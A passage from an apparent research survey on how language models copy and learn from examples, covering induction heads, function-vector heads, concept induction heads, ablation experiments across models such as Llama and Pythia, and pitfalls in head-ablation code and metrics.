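The last two columns exaggerate the advantage of HAPAX. If a task has only two labels, excluding the right one leaves five examples that all show the wrong one, so a model that copies labels will almost always fail. On judging sentiment, excluding the answer lowered the ordinary model's score from 64.6 to 2.7 percent and raised the HAPAX model's from 17.4 to 36.8. The rows on word forms and translation are more informative because excluding the answer made almost no difference there, and the HAPAX model still did at least as well as the ordinary one. Two models with 2.8 billion parameters each gave similar results. On the standard prompts, the ordinary model averaged 23.0 percent overall and the HAPAX model 25.2.

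These models are weak, and some translation scores are close to zero. The comparison therefore shows that simple abstractive abilities can develop when copying is poor, but this may not hold for tasks that only stronger models can do.

The experiment also changes how to interpret the loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens. In two further ordinary training runs, this difference rose suddenly and settled at 0.42 nats, about the value Olsson and colleagues had reported. In the matching HAPAX runs, it stayed near zero and then became negative. The negative values are unsurprising because HAPAX trains a model to do badly on repeated text. Restricting the measure to tokens that induction could not predict gives better evidence. The ordinary model then showed no sudden rise, and its score did not differ significantly from that of the HAPAX model. Much of the sudden rise in the original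 measure seems to come from literal repetition.

### Moving the copying into a separate module

Another way to keep induction heads from forming is to give the model an easier way to copy. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a small module next to the matrix that converts the final residual stream into logits. The module attends to positions in the context as an attention head does, but instead of writing to the residual stream, it turns its attention weights directly into probabilities. The probability of a token is the total attention on its occurrences. The final prediction is a mixture,

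$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v), \qquad \lambda = c\,(1-s).$$

Here $c$ is the probability the model gives to a special token that stands for copying, and $s$ is the share of the module's attention on an extra key that stands for having nothing in the context worth copying. The model learns when to copy using only the usual training loss.

Godey and Artzi compared models with and without the module after training them on 200 billion tokens. In the 1.7-billion-parameter models, they counted a head as an induction head if its prefix-matching score was above 0.3 on 64 random tokens followed by the same 64. The models with the module had 4 induction heads, while ordinary ones had 13 to 15.

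The models with fewer induction heads copied better. Those with full attention in at least some layers predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested, while the ordinary models got worse as the distance grew. At a total length of 2,048 tokens, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 nats on the repeated half, compared with 10.8 nats for uniform guessing. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model copies.

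The researchers suggest that the module takes over work that ordinary models spread across many heads. The module replaces the head but leaves much of the algorithm in place, because its keys presumably still need the information that a previous-token head supplies in the standard circuit.

The module may also help by giving the error signal a second route backwards during training. On the usual route, the signal passes from about 49,000 logits into a much smaller residual stream and loses over 99 percent of its size. It loses less on the second route. When Godey and Artzi blocked the second route in a 135-million-parameter model, most of the benefit disappeared. Some of the improvement in copying may therefore come from better training of the whole network rather than from where the copying takes place.

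### Are induction heads necessary for in-context learning?

Barez and colleagues summarise the ablation evidence by saying that induction heads causally support in-context learning in attention-only models. That claim describes models trained in the ordinary way, so it is consistent with the training experiments. The HAPAX model never went through a sudden formation of many induction heads, yet it acquired abstractive abilities at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. This contradicts the stronger claim that a model must go through such a formation before it can learn tasks from examples.

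It is not yet known whether a model could manage without induction heads. The HAPAX model kept one strong prefix-matching head and some ability to copy, and in Singh and colleagues' small model a single head was enough for the whole task. Şahin and colleagues also tried a stricter version that excluded tokens similar to earlier ones, which removed 52.5 percent of the training tokens. It reduced copying further, but average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9 percent. That fall could come from the loss of copying or from training on fewer tokens.

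One objection to all these experiments is that a model trained differently may learn a substitute, in which case its success reveals little about how ordinary models work. For example, when Singh and colleagues clamped one induction head so that it attended only to the wrong label, the network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried penalising the attention pattern of induction heads, and the model learned to copy by attending one position away from the usual target. When they instead reset the weights of induction heads as they formed in a smaller model, the model formed three times as many as in ordinary training.

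If a model learns an ability through a substitute for induction heads, the ability does not require them, but ordinary models may still use them for the same task. The timing is some evidence that they do not. If ordinary models built their abstractive abilities on induction heads and HAPAX models had to find another way, one might expect the HAPAX models to learn these abilities later, but they did not. Function-vector heads also formed in both kinds of model and mattered for the abstractive tasks, which suggests that both solve these tasks in similar ways.

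Şahin and colleagues also ablated previous-token heads in the trained models. Removing the two strongest brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX model's accuracy fell more gradually as they removed more heads. The two models had the same architecture and random starting weights, so what a model's training rewarded partly determines how much it depends on a particular head.

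## Copying heads in larger models: few-shot tasks and copying by meaning

A model can learn some tasks from examples even when its training discourages copying, but this does not show how large, ordinarily trained models handle such tasks. Two teams tested this by ablating induction heads and measuring few-shot accuracy, and they reached different conclusions. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of learning from examples. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy in larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads.

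### Pattern tasks with meaningless labels

Crosbie and Shutova studied two openly available models, Llama-3-8B with 1,024 heads and InternLM2-20B with 2,304. They scored every head for prefix matching on 50 random tokens repeated four times, then ablated the top 1 percent and the top 3 percent (about 10 and 31 heads in Llama-3-8B). About 3 percent of Llama-3-8B's heads scored 0.3 or higher, so the larger set covers nearly all the heads with a clear induction pattern. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over 500 long passages of ordinary text. As a control, they ablated randomly chosen heads, matching the number of high-scoring heads ablated in each layer.

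In the main tasks, the model sees labelled examples and has to label a new one "Foo" or "Bar". In the repetition task, "X H X H" is Foo and "Z E W F" is Bar. The recursion task uses patterns such as "V D D D", and the centre-embedding task patterns such as "X B V B X". In a fourth task, a fruit followed by an animal is Foo and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is Bar. The labels mean nothing outside the prompt, so the model scores close to chance (50 percent) without examples. With ten examples, it scored as follows:

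| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, recursion | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, centre-embedding | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
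| InternLM2-20B, recursion | 88.5% | 70.3% | 87.1% | 67.5% | 85.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, centre-embedding | 75.3% | 60.1% | 74.3% | 60.2% | 70.7% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

Ablating about ten heads in Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy by up to 31.6 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the random heads. The effect was smaller in InternLM2-20B, and ablating three times as many heads barely increased it on these tasks. On a version of the word task with four labels, however, accuracy fell from 77.3 percent to 67.9 percent with 1 percent of heads ablated, and to 41.3 percent with 3 percent ablated.

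Literal induction cannot solve the word task. At the final colon, a head that matches only the current token would attend to the labels after all the earlier colons, including labels that are wrong for the query. The researchers also excluded examples that shared a word with the query, so "mango monkey" never appeared before "mango shark". If induction heads help with this task, they must therefore match by category.

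On ordinary classification tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. In Llama-3-8B, the targeted ablation of 1 percent of heads removed 63.8 percent of this benefit when the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, while the random ablation removed 11.8 percent. When the task was to judge sentiment, the targeted ablation removed 113 percent, so the model did worse with examples than without them. On hate-speech detection, however, the two ablations showed no clear difference. In InternLM2-20B, randomly ablating 3 percent of heads looked more harmful than the targeted ablation on a task about what pronouns refer to, partly because the random ablation had raised the score without examples.

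By contrast, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that zeroing the attention of the three strongest induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B improved performance on the three letter tasks. The later study removed fewer heads, used a different replacement and tested a newer version of the model, any of which could explain the opposite result.

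### Blocking the attention pattern

Crosbie and Shutova also tried a narrower intervention called attention knockout. They left the selected heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones earlier in the prompt. At the final colon, this hides every example's label.

In Llama-3-8B, blocking the pattern did about as much damage as ablating the heads. With 1 percent of heads affected, accuracy on the repetition task was 65.3 percent with blocking and 59.7 percent with ablation. In InternLM2-20B, blocking usually did more damage than ablation. With 3 percent of heads affected, accuracy on the same task was 61.2 percent with blocking and 72.5 percent with ablation. A blocked head still has to attend somewhere, so it may write misleading information, while an ablated head writes only an average.

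The knockout is good evidence that these heads collect important information from the labels, but weaker evidence that they use it for copying. Knocking out heads that combined the labels into a summary of the task would have the same effect.

### Heads that encode the task

Eric Todd and colleagues showed in 2024 that the outputs of a few heads, averaged over prompts that demonstrate a task, form a summary of the task called a function vector. Adding this vector makes a model perform the task without examples. For instance, the vector for antonyms can make the model give the opposite of a word when nothing in the prompt asks for it.

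Yin and Steinhardt used this group's method to score each head $h$:

1. They ran the model on prompts with ten correct examples of a task $t$ and averaged the head's output, which gives $\bar{h}_t$.
2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt $\tilde{P}$ no longer demonstrated the task.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt, replaced the head's output with $\bar{h}_t$, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose.

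The function-vector score is the average over prompts and tasks of

$$p(y \mid \tilde{P},\, h := \bar{h}_t) - p(y \mid \tilde{P}).$$

This is a form of denoising, with an average in place of a value from one clean run.

In most of the 12 models, adding the summed outputs of the top 2 percent of heads to the residual stream recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffling. Pythia-2.8B was the exception. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a stricter test in Gemma 2-2B, with rules such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. Without examples, the model followed the ABA rule 1 percent of the time. Adding the function vector raised this to 86 percent, while accuracy was 0.5 percent with random vectors of the same length. The researchers multiplied the function vector by 25, so the test doesn't show how strong the signal normally is.

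The model still needed nine other heads to apply the rule. When the researchers zeroed those heads at the final position, accuracy with the vector fell from 86 to 13 percent. A function vector can specify which item to repeat, but another part of the model has to retrieve it, so a task may need both a function vector and copying.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected heads by their sensitivity to the labels in the few-shot examples and found that some push the model towards the right answer and others push it away. Zeroing the second group raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of three Pythia models and two families of rules. The heads in this group resemble the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small.

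### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

The top 2 percent of heads by induction score and by function-vector score were mostly different heads. Yin and Steinhardt found no overlap in seven of the 12 models and 5 to 15 percent overlap in the other five. But the scores were related. In most models, a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked about as high for function vectors.

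The researchers first ablated the highest-scoring heads of each kind without accounting for this relationship. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy most, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads did. As they removed more heads, the two sets overlapped more and their effects converged.

They then ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2 percent of function-vector heads, and ablated function-vector heads while sparing the top 2 percent of induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads now reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, ablating either kind had similar effects. Zeroing the heads' outputs or replacing them with those of other heads gave the same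 general result.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers chose function-vector heads for their causal effect on few-shot answers, but chose induction heads for their attention on random tokens. They used 26 tasks to choose the function-vector heads and 19 others to test them, so the heads were not tailored to the test tasks. Even so, heads chosen for their effect on few-shot tasks in general have an advantage on new ones. That advantage does not explain why the remaining induction heads mattered no more than random heads.

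### Why the results differ

Crosbie and Shutova most likely got a different result because the two sets of heads overlap, and they did not check whether their induction heads also carried function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt's first experiment gave a similar result, but the effect largely disappeared when they left the strongest function-vector heads intact. Those experiments used other models, so testing this explanation directly would require repeating the ablations in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B without removing those heads.

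Yin and Steinhardt mainly emphasize the choice of measure, which helps explain why their conclusion differs from the original hypothesis about induction heads. But this choice cannot explain their disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) offers a reason the measures disagree. After the first few tokens, the damage from ablating function-vector heads stays roughly constant along the text, while the damage from ablating induction heads grows. Subtracting the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th cancels any damage that is equal at both, so the loss difference misses much of what function-vector heads contribute.

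Model size does not resolve the disagreement either. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads matter more as models grow, but Crosbie and Shutova found large effects from induction heads in models bigger than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested.

The tasks probably matter too. In the letter and word tasks, the right answer is a label that appears several times in the prompt, so a head that attends to the right label can copy it. Yin and Steinhardt's set includes tasks such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, where the examples usually do not contain the answer.

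How much each kind of head matters can also depend on how a model was built. *How Depth Growth and Looping* compares an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that applies the same layers repeatedly. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy and induction heads more for the loss difference. But ablating larger numbers of induction heads that were not function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

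Some few-shot learning depends on heads of neither kind. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tested a model on addition problems whose answers are all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. After 16 examples, the model gave the shifted answer 86 percent of the time. Ablating six heads reduced this to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time, so general damage cannot explain the result. These heads seem to pass on the operation "add one" much as an induction head passes on a token. None of them is among the function-vector heads found by the earlier method.

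### Heads that change role during training

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked both kinds of head across eight training snapshots of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared and kept improving afterwards.

Many heads that ended training with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers never saw a head shift from high function-vector scores to high induction scores.

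They suggest that induction may be a simple mechanism that a model learns first and later partly replaces with a better one. This does not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The heads may also continue to do both jobs, with their induction scores falling only because their attention becomes more varied. But ablating function-vector heads without significant induction scores still did considerable harm, which is evidence against this second explanation.

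Models trained with little reward for copying also formed function-vector heads, so these heads do not strictly need to develop from copying heads, though they may still do so in ordinary training.

### Copying a word instead of a token

Function-vector heads identify a task, but translation also requires the model to carry over the meaning of a particular word. The French "pommes de terre" and the English "potatoes" split into different numbers of tokens, so copying one token at a time will not work. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that appear to copy whole words or names. They call these concept induction heads, to distinguish them from the token induction heads of earlier work.

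To find them, the researchers wrote a sequence of random tokens followed by a name of several tokens, $c_1 c_2 \ldots c_m$, and then repeated the random tokens. At the last repeated token, the model should predict $c_1$. In a corrupted version, they replaced the whole first half with other random tokens, so there was nothing to copy. They then patched one head's output at that last position from the clean run into the corrupted run.

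Any copying head might raise the probability of $c_1$. The researchers instead added $c_1$ to the text and measured the probability of $c_2$ at the next position:

$$\text{concept score}(h) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\,P(c_2 \mid h \text{ patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\,\big]$$

A head that raises the probability of $c_2$ from a position two tokens earlier has carried information about more than the next token. The token score replaces the name with random tokens $r_1 r_2 \ldots$ and measures the rise in $P(r_1)$.

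A head might also score well by copying strings of tokens, whether or not they form a word. To check this, the researchers measured the effect on $r_2$, the second random token. In every model, the largest effect on $r_2$ was at most a third of the largest effect for names. But the effects for names were small too. In Llama-2-7b, the leading concept head, 14.1, raised the probability of $c_2$ by only 0.0011, about ten times as much as the next head. A group ablation is therefore a better test than the individual scores.

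The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens within a word. When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane". Earlier research suggests that models gather information about a whole word at its last token.

### Two ablations with opposite effects

Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by the first nine items of a second list, which might contain translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies. The model had to supply the tenth item. A further version used meaningless strings of tokens in both lists. The researchers ran 1,024 prompts for each task and replaced the outputs of the highest-ranking heads of either kind with their averages over ordinary documents. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

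| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little affected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little affected | Falls sharply |
| Copying English words | Little affected | Little affected |
| Capitalising English words | Little affected | Little affected |

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and it is stronger evidence than either ablation alone. If the researchers had ablated only the token heads, nonsense copying might have failed just because almost any damage disrupts it more easily than translation. But ablating the concept heads harms translation and spares nonsense copying, so a difference in fragility can't explain both results, and each set of heads also serves as a control for the other.

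The pattern does not rule out that the two routes share earlier heads or later layers. Ablating a shared component would harm both kinds of task. English copying survives either ablation because the model can use whichever route remains.

Feucht and colleagues compare the effect to deep dyslexia. After a brain injury, one patient with this condition read "canary" as "parrot". He could still reach the meaning of a word without being able to read its letters. When the researchers ablated 32 token heads in Llama-2-7b and prompted it to repeat a sentence containing "my comments to his lines", it produced "my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest. Llama-3-8b replaced a loop in a program with a shorter expression that does the same thing. These are selected examples, and the other models' versions of the program were not equivalent to the original.

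Ablation could not separate concept heads from function-vector heads, because removing either kind damages translation. In each of the two Llama models, one head had the highest score for both roles. Patching did distinguish them. When the researchers copied the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, Llama-2-7b tended to give the word from the first prompt, translated into Chinese. When they copied the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model still translated the word from the second prompt, but into English. Concept heads therefore seem to carry the word's meaning, and function-vector heads the output language. The second effect did not appear for every set of languages, since patching function-vector heads from Spanish-to-Italian into Japanese-to-Chinese did not make the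 model answer in Italian.

### Where the two routes blur

The separation is less clear in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, ablating concept heads also reduced accuracy on nonsense tokens, which suggests that some heads contribute to both routes. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms as well as nonsense copying. That model therefore shows only half of the double dissociation, and its poor translations could reflect a general sensitivity to ablation.

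Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for Pythia. They suggest that its two routes may not have separated fully because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models were trained on at least 2 trillion. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the leading concept heads had high token scores earlier in training, which fits this idea and resembles the change from induction to function vectors. But they found no pattern this clear in Pythia, and the models differ in more than the amount of training.

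The routes also overlap for short words. When Llama-2-7b translates a French word that is a single token, ablating concept heads does less harm than it does for longer words. Copying a one-token word differs little from copying a token.

### Sequences that need more than the current token

Even exact copying can require more than the textbook circuit. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences from blocks that arrange a few random tokens in different fixed orders, such as "b c a" and "c b a". The token after "c" is "a" in the first block and "b" in the second, so a head that attends equally to everything that followed "c" cannot determine which comes next. The main experiments used four orders of eight tokens, each repeated eight times in a shuffled sequence. A harder version combined the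 blocks into larger repeating blocks.

Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence. The researchers then zeroed all the induction heads they had identified using repeated random tokens. The two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest did much worse but remained above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

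The 3-billion-parameter model may have had copying heads that the selection missed, or it may have used another mechanism that the smaller models lacked. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that removing every head that passes the standard test can leave a model with some ability to continue a repeated pattern.

Some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the right continuation as the sequence went on, while induction heads in earlier layers did not. To see what the later heads relied on, the researchers ablated one previous-token head, 13.4, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Induction head 14.3 still attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, although one might expect this matching to fail on the textbook account. But head 14.3 almost completely lost its ability to pick the ones from the right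 kind of block. Presumably other heads still supplied the previous token, while 13.4 had been passing on information about tokens further back.

The same distinction appears in ordinary sentences. When a prompt mentions San Antonio and San Francisco and then refers to the Alamo, the adaptive head 19.3 attends more to "Antonio" at the next "San", while the earlier head 2.3 divides its attention about equally between the two names. The researchers did not ablate the heads on these sentences, so this evidence concerns attention only.

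### Recalling a list in order

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, borrowed a method from research on human memory. People who recall one item from a list tend to recall the items just before or after it next. The researchers gave language models a list of 500 common words in random order, then repeated the 250th word and measured how probable each of the other words was as the next token. They averaged the results over 5,000 random orders to cancel out associations between particular words. They tested the ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

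Five of the eight models gave the highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated one, as induction predicts. Other nearby words gained little probability, unlike in human recall. The probability of the following word was often low. It was highest in the ordinary version of Gemma-2-9b, at 7.1 percent, and about 0.1 percent or less in the Llama models.

In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, this probability was about 4.4 percent with one random head ablated. Ablating 100 induction heads reduced it to 1.4 percent, whereas ablating 100 random heads raised it to 6.9 percent. The contrast was less clear in ordinary Gemma, where ablating 100 induction heads reduced the probability to 0.2 percent and ablating 100 random heads reduced it to 0.5 percent. With only 50 heads ablated, the probability was 0.3 percent for induction heads and 3.7 percent for random heads, which is better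 evidence that induction heads have a specific role in Gemma.

The researchers then asked models to repeat lists of 14 letters after showing them examples of the task. Only the Llama and Qwen models learned to do it. The table gives the probability that, after recalling one letter, the model produced the next letter in the list.

| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads | 50 random heads | 100 induction heads | 100 random heads |
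|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Ablating 50 induction heads hurt performance more than ablating 50 random heads in all four models, most clearly in the instruction-tuned ones. With 100 heads ablated, the random control also failed in three of the four models, and in instruction-tuned Qwen it did worse than the targeted ablation. We can therefore learn little about induction heads from ablating 100 heads, because removing that many heads of any kind disrupts the task.

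Bajaj and colleagues may also have selected a different kind of head from Crosbie and Shutova. Bajaj and colleagues report an average induction score of 0.34 across the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3 percent of heads scored 0.3 or more. The two groups describe essentially the same measure, and their different tokens and sequence lengths seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

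## How code, metrics and controls change an ablation result

Two measurements of the same heads can differ because of code details that a paper may never mention. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for ablating attention heads and found that it wasn't ablating individual heads. This single-author study covers only GPT-2 small and the smaller DistilGPT2, but the problems it describes could arise in any transformer.

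### Zeroing the wrong numbers

In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads computes a vector of 64 numbers, the attention-weighted average of its values. Call this vector $z_h$ for head $h$. The software joins the 12 vectors into one of length 768 and multiplies it by a single output matrix. The layer's output is therefore

$$y = b + \sum_{h=0}^{11} W_O^{(h)} z_h ,$$

where $W_O^{(h)}$ is the block of 64 columns that belongs to head $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Each block has 768 rows, so every head can write to every coordinate of the residual stream. Setting $z_k$ to zero removes the contribution of head $k$ and nothing else.

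The program Huang audited instead zeroed 64 coordinates of the finished output $y$, as if the first 64 belonged to head 0, the next 64 to head 1, and so on. If $S_k$ keeps the coordinates in slice $k$ and sets the rest to zero, this removes

$$S_k\, y = S_k\, b + \sum_{h=0}^{11} S_k\, W_O^{(h)} z_h .$$

Zeroing head $k$'s coordinates after the output matrix has combined the heads removes part of every head's contribution and may leave most of head $k$'s in place. Suppose a layer has two heads that each produce the number 1, and the output matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Multiplying the matrix by the column vector (1, 1) gives an intact output of (3, 7). Zeroing the first head before the multiplication correctly gives (2, 4), but zeroing the first coordinate afterward gives (0, 7).

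Researchers usually intervene through a hook, a function that intercepts a value while the model runs. The output matrix mixes the heads before the attention layer returns its output, so a hook on that output can't isolate one head. The mistake is easy to make because the layer's output is the obvious place to attach a hook. The faulty program also appears to work, since it runs without errors and changes the model's predictions.

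Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads, using a copying task. The two versions' measured effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Two random sets of five would also not overlap 84 percent of the time, so the faulty version was about as good at finding the important heads as choosing at random. In DistilGPT2 the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap.

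Removing some slices may also do more harm than removing others, whatever the heads do. Wang deleted the two coordinates of GPT-2 small's residual stream with the largest typical values, 138 and 447, at every layer. This destroyed 57.5 percent of the model's copying gain, while deleting a random two-dimensional subspace destroyed 0.2 percent. The two coordinates fall in the slices for heads 2 and 6, so the faulty program could make those heads look important in many layers.

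Huang does not estimate how many published results contain this error, and several studies clearly avoid it. Crosbie and Shutova zero-ablate a head by setting its block of the output matrix to zero, which has the same effect as setting $z_k$ to zero. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) states in a footnote that its ablations act on the vectors before the output matrix.

### When accuracy has no room to move

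Huang's copying prompts consist of four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the right answer is the fourth word. GPT-2 small got 99.5 percent of 200 prompts right, but the average log-probability of the right word was −0.83 nats, or a probability of about 44 percent. If an ablation lowered that probability to 29 percent and no other word rose above 20 percent, accuracy would stay the same while the log-probability fell by about 0.4 nats. When accuracy starts this high, it can drop after severe damage but may not change when the model becomes substantially less confident.

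The comparison task was addition, with prompts such as "Q: 7+5=", and GPT-2 small answered none of the 200 prompts correctly. Because accuracy was already zero, no ablation could lower it, and any head whose removal reduced copying accuracy would seem specific to copying. The average log-probability of the correct sum was −7.44 nats, which can still fall if an ablation harms addition.

Using log-probability still does not make addition a good control. The model cannot add, so a lower log-probability for the right sum may only mean that it gives numbers in general less probability. The two tasks also start from very different probabilities, so a fall of 0.41 nats lowers the probability of the right word from 44 to 29 percent in copying, but that of the right sum only from 0.06 to 0.04 percent.

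Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, had similar trouble comparing how much ablations damaged two abilities, recognising a correct written form and producing it. Both scores contained the log-probability of the target, which explained most of the variation in each and was enough to make them tend to move together. A few ablations also did far more damage than the rest, and no way of putting the two scores on a common scale gave a usable comparison, so Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the result.

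### Held-out prompts and matched heads

Choosing the five largest of 144 measured effects favours heads whose effects were overestimated by chance. Huang therefore chose the heads using 100 copying prompts and measured their effects on the other 100. The rankings of all 144 heads from the two halves had a correlation of 0.974, so the choice hardly depended on which prompts were in which half. This rules out overfitting to individual prompts, but not to the template or the pool of words, which both halves share.

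Testing on held-out prompts alone cannot show that the selected heads are unusual, because removing any head may do some damage. Huang compared the five selected heads with 1,000 random sets of five heads. In a second comparison, each random set had the same number of heads per layer as the selected set but included none of the selected heads. Without that exclusion, an important selected head could also appear in the control sets.

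| Average fall in log-probability (nats) | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads, copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads, copying | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Random heads from the same layers, copying | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Five selected heads, copying minus addition | 0.139 | 0.492 |

These results are averages from ablating each of the five heads separately; Huang did not ablate them together. In GPT-2 small, removing one head lowered the correct word's probability by about a third, on a geometric average. None of the 1,000 random sets matched that effect in either comparison. The reported p-value of 0.001 is the smallest possible with 1,000 draws, because it is calculated as $(k+1)/(1000+1)$, where $k$ is the number of draws with an effect at least as large.

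The evidence that the five heads matter specifically for copying is much weaker. Judging from the table, removing them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by 0.273 nats, two-thirds of the effect on copying. The gap between the two effects, 0.139 nats, was not clearly larger than the gap for random heads (p = 0.078). Huang committed in advance to a single rerun, then repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task. The gap shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), while the effect on copying remained far above both controls. In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the selected heads affected copying more than addition (p = 0.001), so the test can detect an effect specific to copying.

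### Important heads that are not induction heads

The five selected heads in GPT-2 small are 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. None is among the model's known induction heads, which are in the middle layers. Those in the name circuit are in layers 5 and 6, and the five that Wang identified are in layers 5 to 7. Heads in layer 0 cannot be textbook induction heads, because a textbook induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer.

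Early heads may matter for copying because much of the model depends on them. Wang found from the weights that layers 0 and 1 mostly contain "broadcasting" heads, whose output many later heads read. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the features linked to heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly concerned single tokens and pairs of adjacent tokens. Removing such basic information would disrupt copying and many other tasks, which fits the damage to addition. But this explanation cannot apply equally to every early head, since others in the same layers had much smaller effects. Head 0.10 may also help in a more specific way, because it acts as a duplicate-token head in the name circuit.

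Another possibility is that some of these heads mainly add a constant that later layers rely on. Huang used only zero ablation, which removes any such constant too. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) checks for this in a small transformer trained on number sequences by replacing the first layer's outputs with their averages. The mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the paper concludes that these outputs barely depend on the input. That conclusion may be too strong, since the error doubled, but the test shows why it is useful to try a replacement value besides zero.

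Huang's result is good evidence that GPT-2 small copies less confidently without these heads. It doesn't establish what the heads do, and Huang does not claim that they "compute induction".

A low rank in single-head ablations does not show that an induction head is unimportant. Other induction heads can keep copying when one is missing, and self-repair may hide part of the loss. In GPT-2 small, Saldaña Ulloa zeroed the strongest induction head and found no damage to copying, while Wang found that freezing five together removed most of the copying gain. Ranking heads by single ablations can therefore pick out heads with some other function and miss the ones that copy.

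### Comparing a head with an MLP

Saldaña Ulloa zeroed the strongest induction head in each of eight small models, then separately zeroed the whole MLP in the same layer. The score measured how well the model completed a copied sequence, and positive values in the table mean damage. The last column gives the number of standard deviations by which the head's effect exceeded the average effect of 24 random heads.

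| Model | Damage from head | Damage from MLP | Head against random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 small | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
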